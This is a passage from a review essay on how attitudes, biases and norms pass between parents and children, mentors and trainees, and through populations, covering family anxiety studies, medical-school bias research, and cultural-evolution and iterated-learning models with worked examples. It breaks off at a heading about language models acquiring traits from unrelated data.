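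An environmental link can also run from child to parent. In King's College London's *New study sheds light on development of anxiety within families*, Eley says that future research should find out whether anxious children make their parents anxious. Ahmadzadeh, Eley and colleagues (2019) tested both directions in *Anxiety in the family*, using children adopted at birth. Children's anxiety at age seven predicted their adoptive mothers' anxiety a year later. Adoptive fathers' anxiety predicted the children's only when the analysis included the fathers' reports about their children, and an anxious father may see more anxiety in his child. The child mental health charity ACAMH adds in its summary, *Child anxiety symptoms affect mothers via an environmental mechanism*, that the children's anxiety was not linked to anxiety problems in their birth families.

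Recent studies find that the overall resemblance is modest. In *The role of child behavioral inhibition in the intergenerational transmission of anxiety*, Bosquet Enlow, Abron and colleagues (2026) followed 541 American mothers and children. Mothers' anxiety during the child's first three years correlated at 0.15 to 0.23 with the child's anxiety at ages three and five. Mothers' anxiety was unrelated to the child's behavioural inhibition, so the correlation was not explained by anxious mothers having warier children.

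Parents may also pass on something broader than a fear of one thing. *Intergenerational transmission of anxiety*, a 2026 study of 211 parents and 253 children, concludes that parents transmit a general vulnerability to anxiety. The experiments on fear show that a parent's reaction can make a toddler avoid a particular toy, but they do not show that many such experiences make a child anxious in general.

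### Bias in people or in places

In 2017 the psychologist Keith Payne and two colleagues proposed a theory called "the bias of crowds", which gives shared surroundings a larger role. They argued that implicit bias reflects situations more than individuals. On this view, an implicit test measures whichever associations come to mind most easily at that moment, and a person's surroundings keep bringing some of them to mind. A child who mostly sees White people in charge and Black people in badly paid jobs would show the resulting association. She would therefore resemble her parents, who see the same things, even if she had learned nothing from them.

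Payne and his colleagues wanted to explain why individuals' scores on these tests are unstable while local averages are steady, and why young children are on average about as biased as adults. Pirchio and colleagues likewise found no significant change in average implicit scores between ages three and nine, although openly expressed prejudice rose and then fell. If bias were a stable attitude learned early, individuals' scores should be stable too.

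Payne and Heidi Vuletich later reanalysed an experiment that had briefly reduced students' implicit bias at several American universities. Within days, the average at each university had moved back towards its earlier level, but individual students had not reliably returned to their own earlier scores. Universities that displayed Confederate monuments tended to have higher average bias. Such monuments may influence students, but they may also be more common in places whose residents are already more biased.

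Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that a noisy test of a personal attitude would produce the same patterns. Suppose that where people live explains 2 per cent of the variation in scores, stable differences between people in the same place explain 48 per cent, and noise explains the other 50 per cent. People's scores on two occasions would correlate at only 0.50. But if researchers tested two separate samples of 1,000 people in each place, the places' averages would correlate at about 0.95, because averaging removes most of the noise and individual differences. So a place's average can be steady even if surroundings have very little influence on any one person.

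Noise would also hide some of the resemblance within families. If parents and children both took tests with a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.40 between their attitudes would appear as only 0.20.

The family studies give some support to each side. Pirchio and colleagues chose schools in similar neighbourhoods with similar proportions of immigrant pupils, yet mothers' subtle prejudice predicted children's scores slightly, which shared surroundings do not easily explain. Muñoz and colleagues found that children in counties with more people from other racial groups favoured their own group less when giving out erasers (*r* = −0.14), but not significantly less when rating whom they liked. White children's preferences did not differ significantly between the five regions. These measures were not implicit, so they do not test Payne's theory directly.

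Individual scores become much more reliable when researchers average tests spread over two years, which suggests that people differ in lasting ways. But most people stay in similar surroundings for that long, so their surroundings could also explain the result. Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing families repeatedly before and after they move. If surroundings matter most, parents' and children's scores should shift towards the average of the new place, but if lasting personal attitudes matter most, the scores should mostly stay the same.

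## Attitudes that pupils and apprentices take from teachers and mentors

People training for a trade or profession enter new surroundings and learn from new people, who are usually not their relatives. Shared genes are therefore less likely to explain why trainees resemble their mentors than why children resemble their parents. But trainees often choose their trade or school, and may have held some of its attitudes before they arrived.

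### How an apprentice learns what to admire

Between 1973 and 1978 the anthropologist Jean Lave studied apprentice tailors in Monrovia, Liberia, where about 250 masters and apprentices worked in Tailors' Alley. In *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996), she argues that deliberate teaching explained little of what the apprentices learned.

According to a summary on downes.ca of her later book, apprentices first learned to sew on buttons, which let them examine finished trousers as a tailor would and see what good work looked like before they could produce it. They then moved from informal, low-status clothes to formal clothes for important occasions. In learning this order, they also learned how Liberian society ranked the people who wore the clothes.

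Each apprentice worked beside a master whose life he expected to have one day. Apprentices came to see why a master tailor deserved respect and, although very poor, had a strong sense of their own worth. Lave writes more about pride than disdain, but an apprentice who has learned to admire a straight seam also has a reason to look down on a crooked one, and perhaps on the person who sewed it.

Some of this learning probably came from other apprentices. Many masters took on a newcomer every few years, so each newcomer worked alongside apprentices with slightly more experience. Lave suspects that much of the learning that Western observers credit to teaching happens between apprentices at similar stages, which would make it horizontal transmission rather than oblique.

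In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, Lave and Etienne Wenger called this kind of learning legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers start with minor but real work and take on more central work as they improve. The extracts in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* present the idea as a way of understanding learning, not as a teaching technique. A personal web page called *Stories from "Situated Learning"* collects the book's examples. They include Mayan midwives in Yucatán, who learn over many years with little formal teaching. They also include a failure, the training of American meat cutters. Some apprentices wrapped meat where they could not see the experienced cutters, so they had little chance to pick up technique or standards.

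The developmental psychologist Barbara Rogoff describes a similar pattern in Indigenous communities of the Americas, which she calls learning by observing and pitching in. Children stay near adults who are working, watch closely and help when they can. In a 2009 experiment, Maricela Correa-Chávez and Rogoff had children aged 5 to 11 wait while someone showed a brother or sister how to make a toy. Guatemalan Mayan children whose mothers had little Western schooling paid more attention to the demonstration and learned more from it than European American children did. The children learned a skill rather than an attitude, but a child who watches adults this closely will also see whom and what they dislike.

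Trevor Marchand studied building crafts by taking part in the work. Craftsmanship's *The Intelligent Hand* recounts how he went to northern Nigeria as an architecture student to study mud-brick building and ended up working as a labourer. In *Muscles, Morals and Mind* (2008), he draws on later fieldwork with minaret builders in Yemen, mud masons in Mali and woodwork trainees in London. He argues that apprenticeship shapes the person as well as teaching the skill, and that craftspeople communicate much of what they know through the body instead of words.

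### What fieldwork can show about cause

An anthropologist who spends years in a workshop can see whom the apprentices watch, what they do first and how little anyone explains. It is harder to show where an apprentice's pride came from, because this kind of fieldwork rarely measures attitudes before and after training or compares apprentices with similar people who entered another trade. Someone may become a tailor because they already admire fine clothes. Mayan midwives often have a mother or grandmother who is a midwife, so all the problems with the family studies apply to them too.

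At least 85 per cent of the apprentices in the Liberian study finished and went on working as tailors, so the loss of apprentices with different attitudes can explain only a little of the resemblance between those who stayed and their masters. The boys who entered the trade may still have been unusual from the start.

Formal tests might not settle the matter either. When Lave gave the tailors math problems in experiments, they solved them very differently from how they handled quantities in their shops. A questionnaire about pride could similarly miss attitudes that tailors show only at work.

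### The hidden curriculum in medicine

Philip Jackson coined the term "hidden curriculum" in 1968 for the informal rules, beliefs and attitudes that pupils must take on, alongside the official rules, to succeed at school (*What We Don't Know We Are Teaching*, 2006). The sociologist Frederic Hafferty applied the idea to medicine. For example, a student may hear in a lecture that every patient deserves respect, then see on the ward which patients the doctors make fun of. In *Beyond curriculum reform* (1998), Hafferty urged medical schools to look at what students learn instead of what they are taught, and suggested searching for the hidden curriculum in a school's policies, assessments, spending decisions and slang.

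Neelon (2021) quotes Hafferty as saying that medical students do most of their learning outside formal courses. That would be hard to measure, and much of the research consists of interviews and descriptions. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón et al., 2025) reviewed 29 papers and excluded quantitative research. Of these, 27 described benefits, such as a stronger professional identity, and 17 described harms, such as the reinforcement of hierarchy. These counts show what researchers have noticed, but not how strongly the hidden curriculum affects students.

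### Remarks about Black patients

*Medical School Experiences Associated with Change in Implicit Racial Bias* (van Ryn, Hardeman and colleagues, 2015) uses data from the Medical Student CHANGES study, which measured students' attitudes at the beginning and end of their training. In 2010 the researchers invited 5,823 first-year students at 49 randomly selected American medical schools to take part. Of these, 81 per cent responded, and 84 per cent of the respondents took part again in their final semester in 2014. The researchers excluded students who had taken a break or progressed slowly, as well as Black students, because they were studying other students' attitudes towards Black people. This left 3,547 students who had taken the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) both times.

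In the final survey, 48.7 per cent of the students said they had heard supervising doctors make negative remarks about Black patients. These students finished with IAT scores about 0.03 further towards a preference for White people than students who did not report such remarks but had started with the same score and reported similar training and contact with Black people (*p* = .026). The difference was only about 7 per cent of a standard deviation (about 0.43).

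Students who heard the remarks did not necessarily become more biased than they had been. *The Value of Interracial Contact for Reducing Anti-Black Bias Among Non-Black Physicians* (Onyeador, Wittlin and colleagues, 2020), a later report on the same cohort, gives average scores of 0.48 at the start of medical school and 0.46 at the end. A gap of 0.03 between students who had heard such remarks and those who had not would fit almost no change in the first group and a slight fall in the second. *Implicit bias assessment by career stage in medical education training*, a 2025 review, nevertheless attributes greater bias to the remarks, which an observational study cannot establish.

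Doctors who disparage patients are stating an attitude in words, so the channel is explicit, even though they do not intend the remark as a lesson. The student is in much the same position as Tom, who heard his uncle complain about dogs at dinner. The study measured attitudes implicitly, but students clearly remembered the remarks, and it did not test whether they were aware of any influence on themselves.

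It is not quite fair to conclude that formal training mattered less than the remarks, because van Ryn and colleagues adjusted the two results differently. When they adjusted only for starting scores, students who had attended a seminar on minority health finished with scores about 0.04 lower than those who had not, and the difference for remarks was just as large in the other direction. The seminar result stopped being significant after they adjusted for six other measures of training, many of which overlapped with it, but at that stage they adjusted the result for remarks for only one other measure. The margin of error for seminars, from −0.05 to 0.01, still included a benefit as large as the apparent harm from remarks.

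Students who had taken an IAT as part of their course also had lower final scores, by about 0.05. They may have learned about their own bias or had better instructors, but practice at the test could also have lowered their scores.

### What students bring and what they remember

Onyeador and colleagues found that students who reported more of these remarks at the end of medical school had already felt slightly cooler towards Black people at the beginning (*r* = −0.04). By graduation the correlation was −0.10. The increase is consistent with the remarks influencing students, but part of the link existed before they had met the doctors. Some students may have chosen specialties or hospitals where such talk was common.

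The study also depended on what students noticed and recalled over four years. A student who agreed with a doctor's remark might not have thought it negative, which would hide some of the influence. Van Ryn and colleagues asked 1,778 students in the year above to rate the racial climate at the same schools, and the two years' ratings agreed closely. They did not check the reports of doctors' remarks this way.

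Students can also learn from a mentor how not to behave. In *Clinical teachers as positive and negative role models*, 46.8 per cent of students identified at least one teacher as a negative role model. If some students adopt a doctor's contempt and others react against it, the average effect could be small even though the doctor influenced many of them.

### Later reports on the same students

Three later reports covered explicit bias, meaning openly expressed attitudes, or other groups of patients. Burke, Dovidio and colleagues (2017), in *Informal Training Experiences and Explicit Bias Against African Americans among Medical Students*, analysed 2,922 students. *The mixed impact of medical school* (2015) examined attitudes towards people with obesity among 1,795 students. Wittlin, Dovidio and colleagues (2019), in *Contact and role modeling predict bias against lesbian and gay individuals*,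 followed 2,940 students into the second year of residency, the hospital training after medical school. Onyeador and colleagues followed 3,134 trainees to the same stage to study racial bias.

| Report | Attitudes towards | When measured | Did remarks or biased behaviour predict more implicit bias? | More explicit bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Ryn and colleagues | Black people | End of medical school | Yes | Not tested |
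| Burke and colleagues | Black people | End of medical school | Not tested | Yes |
| *The mixed impact of medical school* | People with obesity | End of medical school | Yes | Yes |
| Onyeador and colleagues | Black people | Two years later | No | No |
| Wittlin and colleagues | Lesbian and gay people | Two years later | No | Yes |

The link with implicit bias appeared only when students reported the remarks and took the test in the same survey. It may have faded as they moved to new hospitals, or it may never have been causal. The later null result for racial bias is compatible with either no lasting influence or a very small one. For each standard deviation of exposure to remarks, the estimated increase in implicit bias was 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.02. The association that van Ryn and colleagues found is roughly 0.04 on the same scale, which is within the later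 study's margin of error.

Students' own contact with Black people predicted their later attitudes more consistently. Those who described this contact as more favourable had less implicit and explicit bias during residency, but the differences were again tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations in the fullest analysis. Students who began with warmer attitudes also later reported more favourable contact, so the influence may run both ways.

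A student may repeat a doctor's joke to fit in without sharing the attitude behind it. Burke and colleagues found that students who had witnessed negative racial comments or jokes were more willing to express bias themselves, but these students may have learned what they could safely say. *Beyond Words*, a 2026 article on language in medical records, cites similar evidence about disparaging humour and notes that junior members of a hierarchy are under pressure to conform.

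Experiments could separate such influence from the attitudes that students already hold, but few exist. Onyeador and colleagues cite one from 1994, in which White women expressed more racist views after seeing a peer condone racism than after seeing one condemn it. That experiment used a peer rather than a mentor, and it measured what the women said soon afterwards. Researchers could not ethically assign students to racist supervisors. But where hospitals assign students to teams by lottery, researchers could compare students who worked under different doctors, and ask several students on each team what they had heard.

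### Teachers who are anxious about mathematics

Teachers may also convey an attitude that they would prefer to hide. In *Female teachers' math anxiety affects girls' math achievement* (2010), Sian Beilock and three colleagues followed 17 female teachers in American primary schools and 117 of their first- and second-grade pupils, 65 girls and 52 boys, for a school year. Most of the pupils were six to eight years old. At the start of the year, the pupils' maths scores were unrelated to their teacher's anxiety about the subject. By the end, girls with more anxious teachers had lower scores, but boys did not.

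These girls were also more likely to believe that boys are good at mathematics and girls are good at reading. To measure this belief, the researchers told the children about one pupil who was good at mathematics and another who was good at reading, without saying whether either was a boy or a girl, and then asked the children to draw both. The girls' beliefs statistically accounted for the link between their teacher's anxiety and their scores. But the researchers measured beliefs and scores at the same time of year, so some girls may have adopted the stereotype because they were struggling.

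The study included only 17 teachers, so one or two unusual classes could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers also did not record what anxious teachers did in lessons. These teachers may have looked tense, praised boys more or spent less time on mathematics, and only some of these behaviours would pass on an attitude.

Marjorie Schaeffer, Beilock and colleagues published a larger replication in 2021. Pupils of more anxious teachers again learned less mathematics, but this time the link held for boys as well as girls. If the harm came mainly from girls identifying with an anxious woman, we would not expect it to affect boys. Less effective teaching could explain why both learned less.

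An experiment that randomly assigned pupils to teachers gives some support to the original pattern. Heather Antecol, Ozkan Eren and Serkan Ozbeklik analysed its data in *The Effect of Teacher Gender on Student Achievement in Primary School* (2015). Girls scored lower in mathematics if they had a female teacher without a strong background in the subject, but not if her background was strong. Boys did not score lower with the teachers who lacked that background, so it is unlikely that these women simply taught mathematics badly to everyone. The random assignment also makes it unlikely that the result reflects which families chose which teachers. However, the experiment did not measure teachers' anxiety or girls' beliefs, so it cannot show that an attitude passed between them.

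Pupils also learn from one another what their teachers do not discuss. Lave describes Laurie Olsen's two-year study of a high school near San Francisco, where most staff did not mention racial segregation and called the school fairly harmonious. When Olsen asked people to map the school's social groups, teachers divided the students by academic track. American students divided them by race, while recent immigrants divided them by nationality, language and time in the country. As the immigrants settled in, they learned to find a place in the racial groups that other students recognised.

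## How attitudes spread through populations and down generations

A mentor may pass an attitude to a handful of trainees. Whether it becomes common depends on what those trainees pass on and on whom everyone else is copying. Researchers in cultural evolution study how beliefs, habits and skills become more or less common as people learn them from one another. They ask whom learners copy, and what happens to an idea after many people have learned it in turn. A tendency too small to notice in one learner can have a large effect over many generations, because it acts again each time someone learns.

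### Whom people copy

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used mathematical models to work out the effects of different ways of copying. One of these is conformist transmission, in which learners adopt the most common attitude even more often than its share of the population would suggest. If each learner copied one person at random, an attitude held by 60 per cent of people would on average stay at 60 per cent. Now suppose that each learner looks at three random people and sides with the majority. If *p* is the attitude's current share, its share in the next generation is:

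new share = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three people hold the attitude, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. An attitude that starts at 60 per cent rises to about 65, 72, 80 and 90 per cent over four generations. One that starts below 50 per cent dies out in the same way. Conformity can keep neighbouring communities different even when people move between them, because newcomers tend to adopt the local majority's view.

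Learners can also copy people whom others admire. In a 2001 paper on the evolution of prestige, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people defer to those with valuable skills in return for the chance to learn from them. A newcomer who can't yet judge skill can watch whom others defer to. In a 2012 experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, children were more inclined to learn from an adult if bystanders had paid attention to them. But a learner often can't tell which of an admired person's habits led to their success, and may copy irrelevant ones too. An apprentice tailor, for example, may pick up his master's opinion of a neighboring group while learning to sew like him.

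A third tendency is to copy members of one's own group. This is hard to study with real groups because their members are also familiar and similar to one another. Montrey and Shultz (2021), in *Copy the In-group*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning American adults to two groups. Participants guessed which of two nests a simulated rabbit was in. In each of 20 rounds, they chose three earlier players from either group and saw which nest those players had picked. They could also pay for a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Neither group had better information than the other.

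Among the 324 participants in the first experiment, 62 per cent of agreements were with members of their own group. Much of this bias arose because participants chose to watch their own group more often, but some remained after the researchers accounted for that. Most participants said their own group was no more reliable than the other, but they also favoured it. In a second experiment with 216 people, 71 per cent of agreements were with participants' own group when they could observe only one person, compared with 56 per cent when they could observe four.

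The two groups' guesses also diverged, although everyone had equal access to both groups' guesses. The difference was small, and it grew over successive generations of players in the first experiment but not in the second. Guessing where a rabbit is hiding is very different from disliking someone, but the experiments show that a meaningless label can affect whom people learn from. Sharing a group may help people pick up attitudes but may not be necessary, since the Asian and Pacific Islander students in the television experiments picked up a bias from White characters.

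### When actions back up a belief

People can easily mislead others with words. In 2009 Henrich proposed that learners protect themselves by watching for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, actions that people would be reluctant to take if they did not hold the belief they profess. If a woman says that blue mushrooms are safe and then eats one, she is probably sincere, because anyone who thought them poisonous would refuse. The display need not involve any sacrifice for someone who holds the belief.

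Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022) describe Henrich's model in *Explaining costly religious practices*. Learners are more likely to adopt beliefs and practices that are common or that successful people have. They also give more weight to a belief if its holder acts on it, and a practice seems less burdensome once they hold a belief that justifies it. For example, a churchgoer who gives money away makes belief in a heavenly reward more credible, and people who come to believe in the reward are then more willing to give. If the practice is not too burdensome, the population ends up with either everyone adopting both the belief and the practice or everyone rejecting both. Once enough people have adopted them, the rest follow. A practice can spread even if it harms the people who follow it.

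Applied to attitudes, the theory suggests that children will take little notice of a parent who praises a neighbouring people but avoids them. This fits the earlier Italian experiment, in which an adult's manner seemed to influence children more than his words did. But a cold manner requires almost no sacrifice, so the children may have trusted behaviour more than words regardless of what the adult gave up.

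Most tests of the theory concern religion. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* (Ishii and Watanabe, 2024) analysed an international survey covering 43 countries or regions. The main sample was 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981, who reported whether they believed in God and how often each parent had attended religious services during their childhood. The researchers counted weekly attendance as a credibility-enhancing display. They also calculated the percentage of older people in each country who took part in other religious activities at least weekly.

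All three measures predicted belief. The odds of believing were 1.81 times as high for people whose mothers had attended weekly, and 2.89 times as high for those whose fathers had. For someone with an otherwise even chance of believing, that means a chance of about 64 or 74 per cent, respectively. The odds also roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the share of older people who were active. A father's attendance made more difference in countries where few older people were active (an odds ratio of 4.18) than where many were (2.00), perhaps because children in the less active countries had fewer other examples.

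Some of these details differed in another generation. Among 7,632 people born between 1981 and 1990, the odds ratio was larger for mothers' attendance (2.94) than for fathers' (1.83), and the link between parents' attendance and belief in God no longer clearly depended on how active older people were. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link with parents' behaviour in general than for any claim about which parent matters more.

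Ishii and Watanabe describe the link with older people's activity as conformist learning, but conformity in Boyd and Richerson's sense means that learners follow the majority out of proportion to its size. The link does not show this. If young people each copied one older person at random, belief would also be more common where more older people were religious.

It is also hard to separate the effect of parents' religious actions from other influences, because religious parents usually also talk about religion, teach prayers and take their children to services. Ishii and Watanabe describe a 2017 study by Lanman and Buhrmester that controlled for some of this, namely how much the important people in a respondent's childhood had talked about religion or taught it. Parents' religious actions still predicted belief in gods. The review *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes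 a cross-cultural study in which parents' displays predicted supernatural beliefs much better than thinking style or the ability to imagine other minds did.

Studies that ask adults about their childhood depend on memory, and believers may remember their parents as more devout than they were. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (2026) instead followed young Americans over time. How often parents took part in rituals predicted their children's belief more strongly than the family's material security did, although the researchers advise interpreting this result cautiously. In all these studies, shared genes could also explain some of the similarity between parents and children. Religiousness was one of the attitudes with the largest genetic effects in the study of adoptive families described earlier.

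Some evidence comes from outside religion, where a belief is less likely to run in families. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* cites research in which people were more likely to install solar panels if those who recommended them had installed their own. Installing panels clearly costs money, but owners may also be better at explaining them.

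A rival account, signalling theory, explains costly displays by the benefits they bring. A churchgoer who gives generously may earn the trust of other members, who then help her in business or look after her children. Brusse and colleagues point out that this differs from imitation, because people can favour someone without adopting her beliefs. Signalling explains how a community identifies its believers, whereas Henrich's theory explains how it gains new ones. But his theory assumes that learners trust costly displays. The two processes could easily operate together, and a field study of religious leaders in Indonesia found support for both. Brusse and colleagues conclude that few studies have compared them directly. A better test would measure whether observers come to share the belief or only to trust the person who holds it.

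### Learning to share in the Congo Basin

People in many places learn how to treat another group by living beside it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) describes research in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. BaYaka expect anyone who has food to share it widely, while Bandongo treat resources as family property and share according to kinship and status. The two groups also exchange meat, labour, crops and clothing, often between families that regard each other as kin.

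The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. Their answers differed sharply between the two peoples:

| How adults said they learned | Bandongo, within their own group | Bandongo, with BaYaka | BaYaka, within their own group | BaYaka, with Bandongo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From instruction | 63% | 43% | 13% | 10% |
| By observing or imitating | 23% | 34% | 77% | 71% |

Mothers and fathers were among the people both groups named most often, but peers, grandmothers and wider family mattered too. Nine of the 31 BaYaka adults said they had learned to share with Bandongo from Bandongo themselves. Most research on prejudice leaves out this route and considers only what children learn about another group from their own.

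Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that Bandongo rely more on instruction because their rules are more complicated. BaYaka also have more chances to watch, since their homes are closer together and less private. However, adults may forget the less obvious ways they learned. No BaYaka adult mentioned being sent to share food, although the researchers had seen children carrying plates to other households every evening. One BaYaka man said, "I learned to share myself, by looking at other people". Someone who learns something by watching may easily think they worked it out alone.

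The researchers published their design in advance, along with their prediction that children would learn how to share within their own group before they learned how to share with the other. The 179 participants, both children and adults, chose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person, once for a recipient from each ethnic group. The prediction failed. Bandongo children's choices matched those of adults at an estimated 13.3 years for their own group and 12.2 for the other. For BaYaka children, the estimates were 11.5 and 12.5.

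Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children who regularly see the two groups cooperate learn both sets of norms at about the same time. The interviews make this plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it. Adults shared in an estimated 36 to 45 per cent of choices, while the estimated rate before any social learning was 42 per cent. Because the youngest children and adults differed so little, it was hard to estimate when children learned each set of norms, and the plausible ages for each ranged from about five or six to at least 18. The sample was also smaller than planned, and the researchers warn that an anonymous game may not reflect how people share with neighbours they know.

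### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The BaYaka children who carried plates saw only particular meals and households, and each child had to work out a general rule from them. Researchers disagree about how much of the result comes from the person the learner watched and how much the learner supplies.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain culture mainly by copying and selection. People copy one another imperfectly, and some variants spread because they are common, useful or associated with admired people. The three researchers accept that learners must infer what others think and often get it wrong. But individual mistakes need not destroy a tradition, because learners who consult several people, or follow the majority, can average out many of the errors. This account readily explains why people with similar minds speak different languages and keep different food taboos. The rabbit game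 is a small example, since random labels alone made two groups' behaviour diverge.

Dan Sperber, Olivier Morin and Nicolas Claidière put more weight on reconstruction. On their view, a learner gets only cues, such as a scowl or half of a story, and builds an idea from them using existing knowledge and expectations. If learners share those expectations, their mistakes change an idea in the same direction, and it drifts towards forms that people find easy to understand and remember. Sperber calls these forms attractors. A joke can survive a bad telling because the listener works out how it should have gone. A tradition may therefore last because each generation rebuilds it in much the same way, even though nobody copies it accurately.

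An experiment with invented aliens shows how this could produce a stereotype. In *The Spontaneous Formation of Stereotypes via Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014) had people learn which attributes belonged to which aliens. The pairings were random at first, and each person's answers became the material for the next person in the chain. Over time, aliens that looked alike came to share attributes, though nobody in the chain had held this stereotype at the start or set out to create one. The pairings also became easier to learn, and people could use them to guess the attributes of aliens they had never seen.

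The aliens differed in colour, shape and movement. In a follow-up paper, Hutchison and colleagues (2017) report that colour dominated the final structure in more than 70 per cent of the chains. If each chain had only accumulated random errors, the three features should have dominated about equally often. The result suggests that people shared a tendency to sort by colour, although it doesn't show whether the tendency was inborn or learned.

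Each side can account for much of the other's evidence. If an idea has several attractors, reconstruction may produce a few stable versions of it, and selective copying may then determine which one a community adopts. The two sides disagree mainly about which process has more influence. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) note that researchers long considered conformity central to explaining why arbitrary traditions last, but that newer theory gives cognitive biases a larger role. One test is to start many transmission chains from different versions of an idea. The chains should become more alike if reconstruction dominates and keep their differences if faithful copying does.

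### A chain of learners who share an expectation

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows how strong reconstruction could be. Griffiths and Kalish studied iterated learning, in which people learn from others who learned in the same way. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and combines this with the evidence to get a posterior, the updated probability. The learners in the study sample from the posterior, so a learner who gives a hypothesis a 30 per cent chance adopts it 30 per cent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share a prior, the chance that a learner adopts a hypothesis moves towards its prior probability, whatever the first person in the chain believed.

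Suppose that people choosing a partner from group A or group B are either biased towards A or neutral. A biased person picks A 90 per cent of the time, and a neutral person picks A 50 per cent of the time. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.2 for "biased", watches one choice by the person before, and adopts one of the two dispositions. If the learner sees A, the posterior probability of "biased" is:

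(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.31

If the learner sees B, the same calculation gives 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.05. A biased demonstrator picks A nine times in ten, so the chance that the first learner becomes biased is:

0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28

After a neutral demonstrator, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.18. The second learner has a 28 per cent chance of watching a biased person and a 72 per cent chance of watching a neutral one:

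0.28 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.18 ≈ 0.21

The chance is about 0.20 for the third learner and for every learner after that. In a chain that began with a neutral person, the chance would rise from 0.18 to the same 0.20.

The proportion of biased learners settles at the prior, 0.20, because every learner starts with that same prior while the first demonstrator's influence shrinks at each step. When 20 per cent of demonstrators are biased, learners see A 58 per cent of the time and B 42 per cent. The proportion who become biased is then 0.58 × 0.31 + 0.42 × 0.05, which is 0.20 again. Individual learners still vary, so a long chain keeps switching between biased and neutral and is biased about a fifth of the time.

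Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had people learn how one quantity depended on another, then used each person's answers to train the next. Over successive learners, the answers moved towards the relationships that people were already inclined to expect. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes similar experiments with miniature languages. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared as the languages passed from learner to learner, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

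### How the result depends on the learners

If each learner sees more choices, the original bias lasts longer. With ten choices each, the first learner after a biased demonstrator has an 80 per cent chance of becoming biased, and the tenth has a 25 per cent chance. But as long as learners sample from their posteriors, the chance still settles at 20 per cent further down the chain.

Learners who instead always adopt the most likely hypothesis lose the bias at the first step if each sees only one choice, and it never returns. Even after seeing an A, such a learner puts the chance of bias at only 31 per cent and concludes that the demonstrator is neutral. If learners see three choices each, they become biased when all three are A, which happens 73 per cent of the time after a biased demonstrator and 12.5 per cent of the time after a neutral one.

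| Choices each learner sees | First learner biased (sampling) | Tenth learner biased (sampling) | Long-run share biased (sampling) | Long-run share biased (likeliest hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 80% | 25% | 20% | 44% |

We can no longer infer the prior from the long-run share. In the three-choice case, any prior for bias between about 15 and 60 per cent would lead to the same long-run share of 32 per cent. Griffiths and Kalish show more generally that hypotheses with a high prior still tend to dominate among such learners, but that the outcome also depends on how much evidence learners see and how noisy it is.

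The original result also requires that learners know how biased and neutral people behave, and that some evidence be ambiguous. If biased people always picked A and neutral people always picked B, each disposition would pass down the chain unchanged. The result also requires that the amount of evidence not keep growing from one learner to the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that if each learner trains for slightly longer than the one before, the chain can preserve what it started with indefinitely.

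For attitudes, a further assumption is that learners adopt whatever disposition they infer. This is reasonable for language, because a child who works out what language her parents speak will normally speak it too. But a student who works out that a doctor is prejudiced may decide to be nothing like him. The prior need not be innate. It includes everything that makes a learner quicker to adopt one hypothesis than another, such as limits on memory or what the learner has seen on television. A chain that settles on a prejudice could therefore reflect a prejudice the learners had already picked up elsewhere.

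Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Extremists Win* that real learners don't all share a prior either. Suppose half the learners in the example have a prior of 0.2 for bias and the other half have a prior of 0.99, they come in random order, and each sees ten choices. In the long run, about 71 per cent of learners end up biased, although the average prior is just under 60 per cent. Learners who start out nearly certain are hard to persuade, so they influence the others more than the others influence them.

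People also learn from more than one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled a large population choosing between two languages. Each learner heard three utterances, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and had a prior of 0.6 for one of the languages. When all three utterances came from one speaker, 60 per cent of the population ended up with the favoured language, as Griffiths and Kalish's result predicts. When the utterances could come from different speakers and the two languages started out equally common, 98 per cent did, even with a prior of only 0.51.

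The outcome also depended on how many people spoke each language at the start. With a prior of 0.6, the favoured language took over only if at least about 45 per cent of the population spoke it initially. Otherwise, the other language took over. Learners who heard a mixture but had to settle on one language chose the more common one disproportionately often, which Boyd and Richerson call conformist transmission. Smith warns that chains with one person per generation may therefore be a poor guide to whole populations. He also suggests that learners might not behave this way if they realise that different speakers may use different languages. Similarly, if a child notices that her uncle dislikes a group but her aunt doesn't, she need not treat their views as samples of a single family attitude.

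## Language models that acquire a trait from unrelated data

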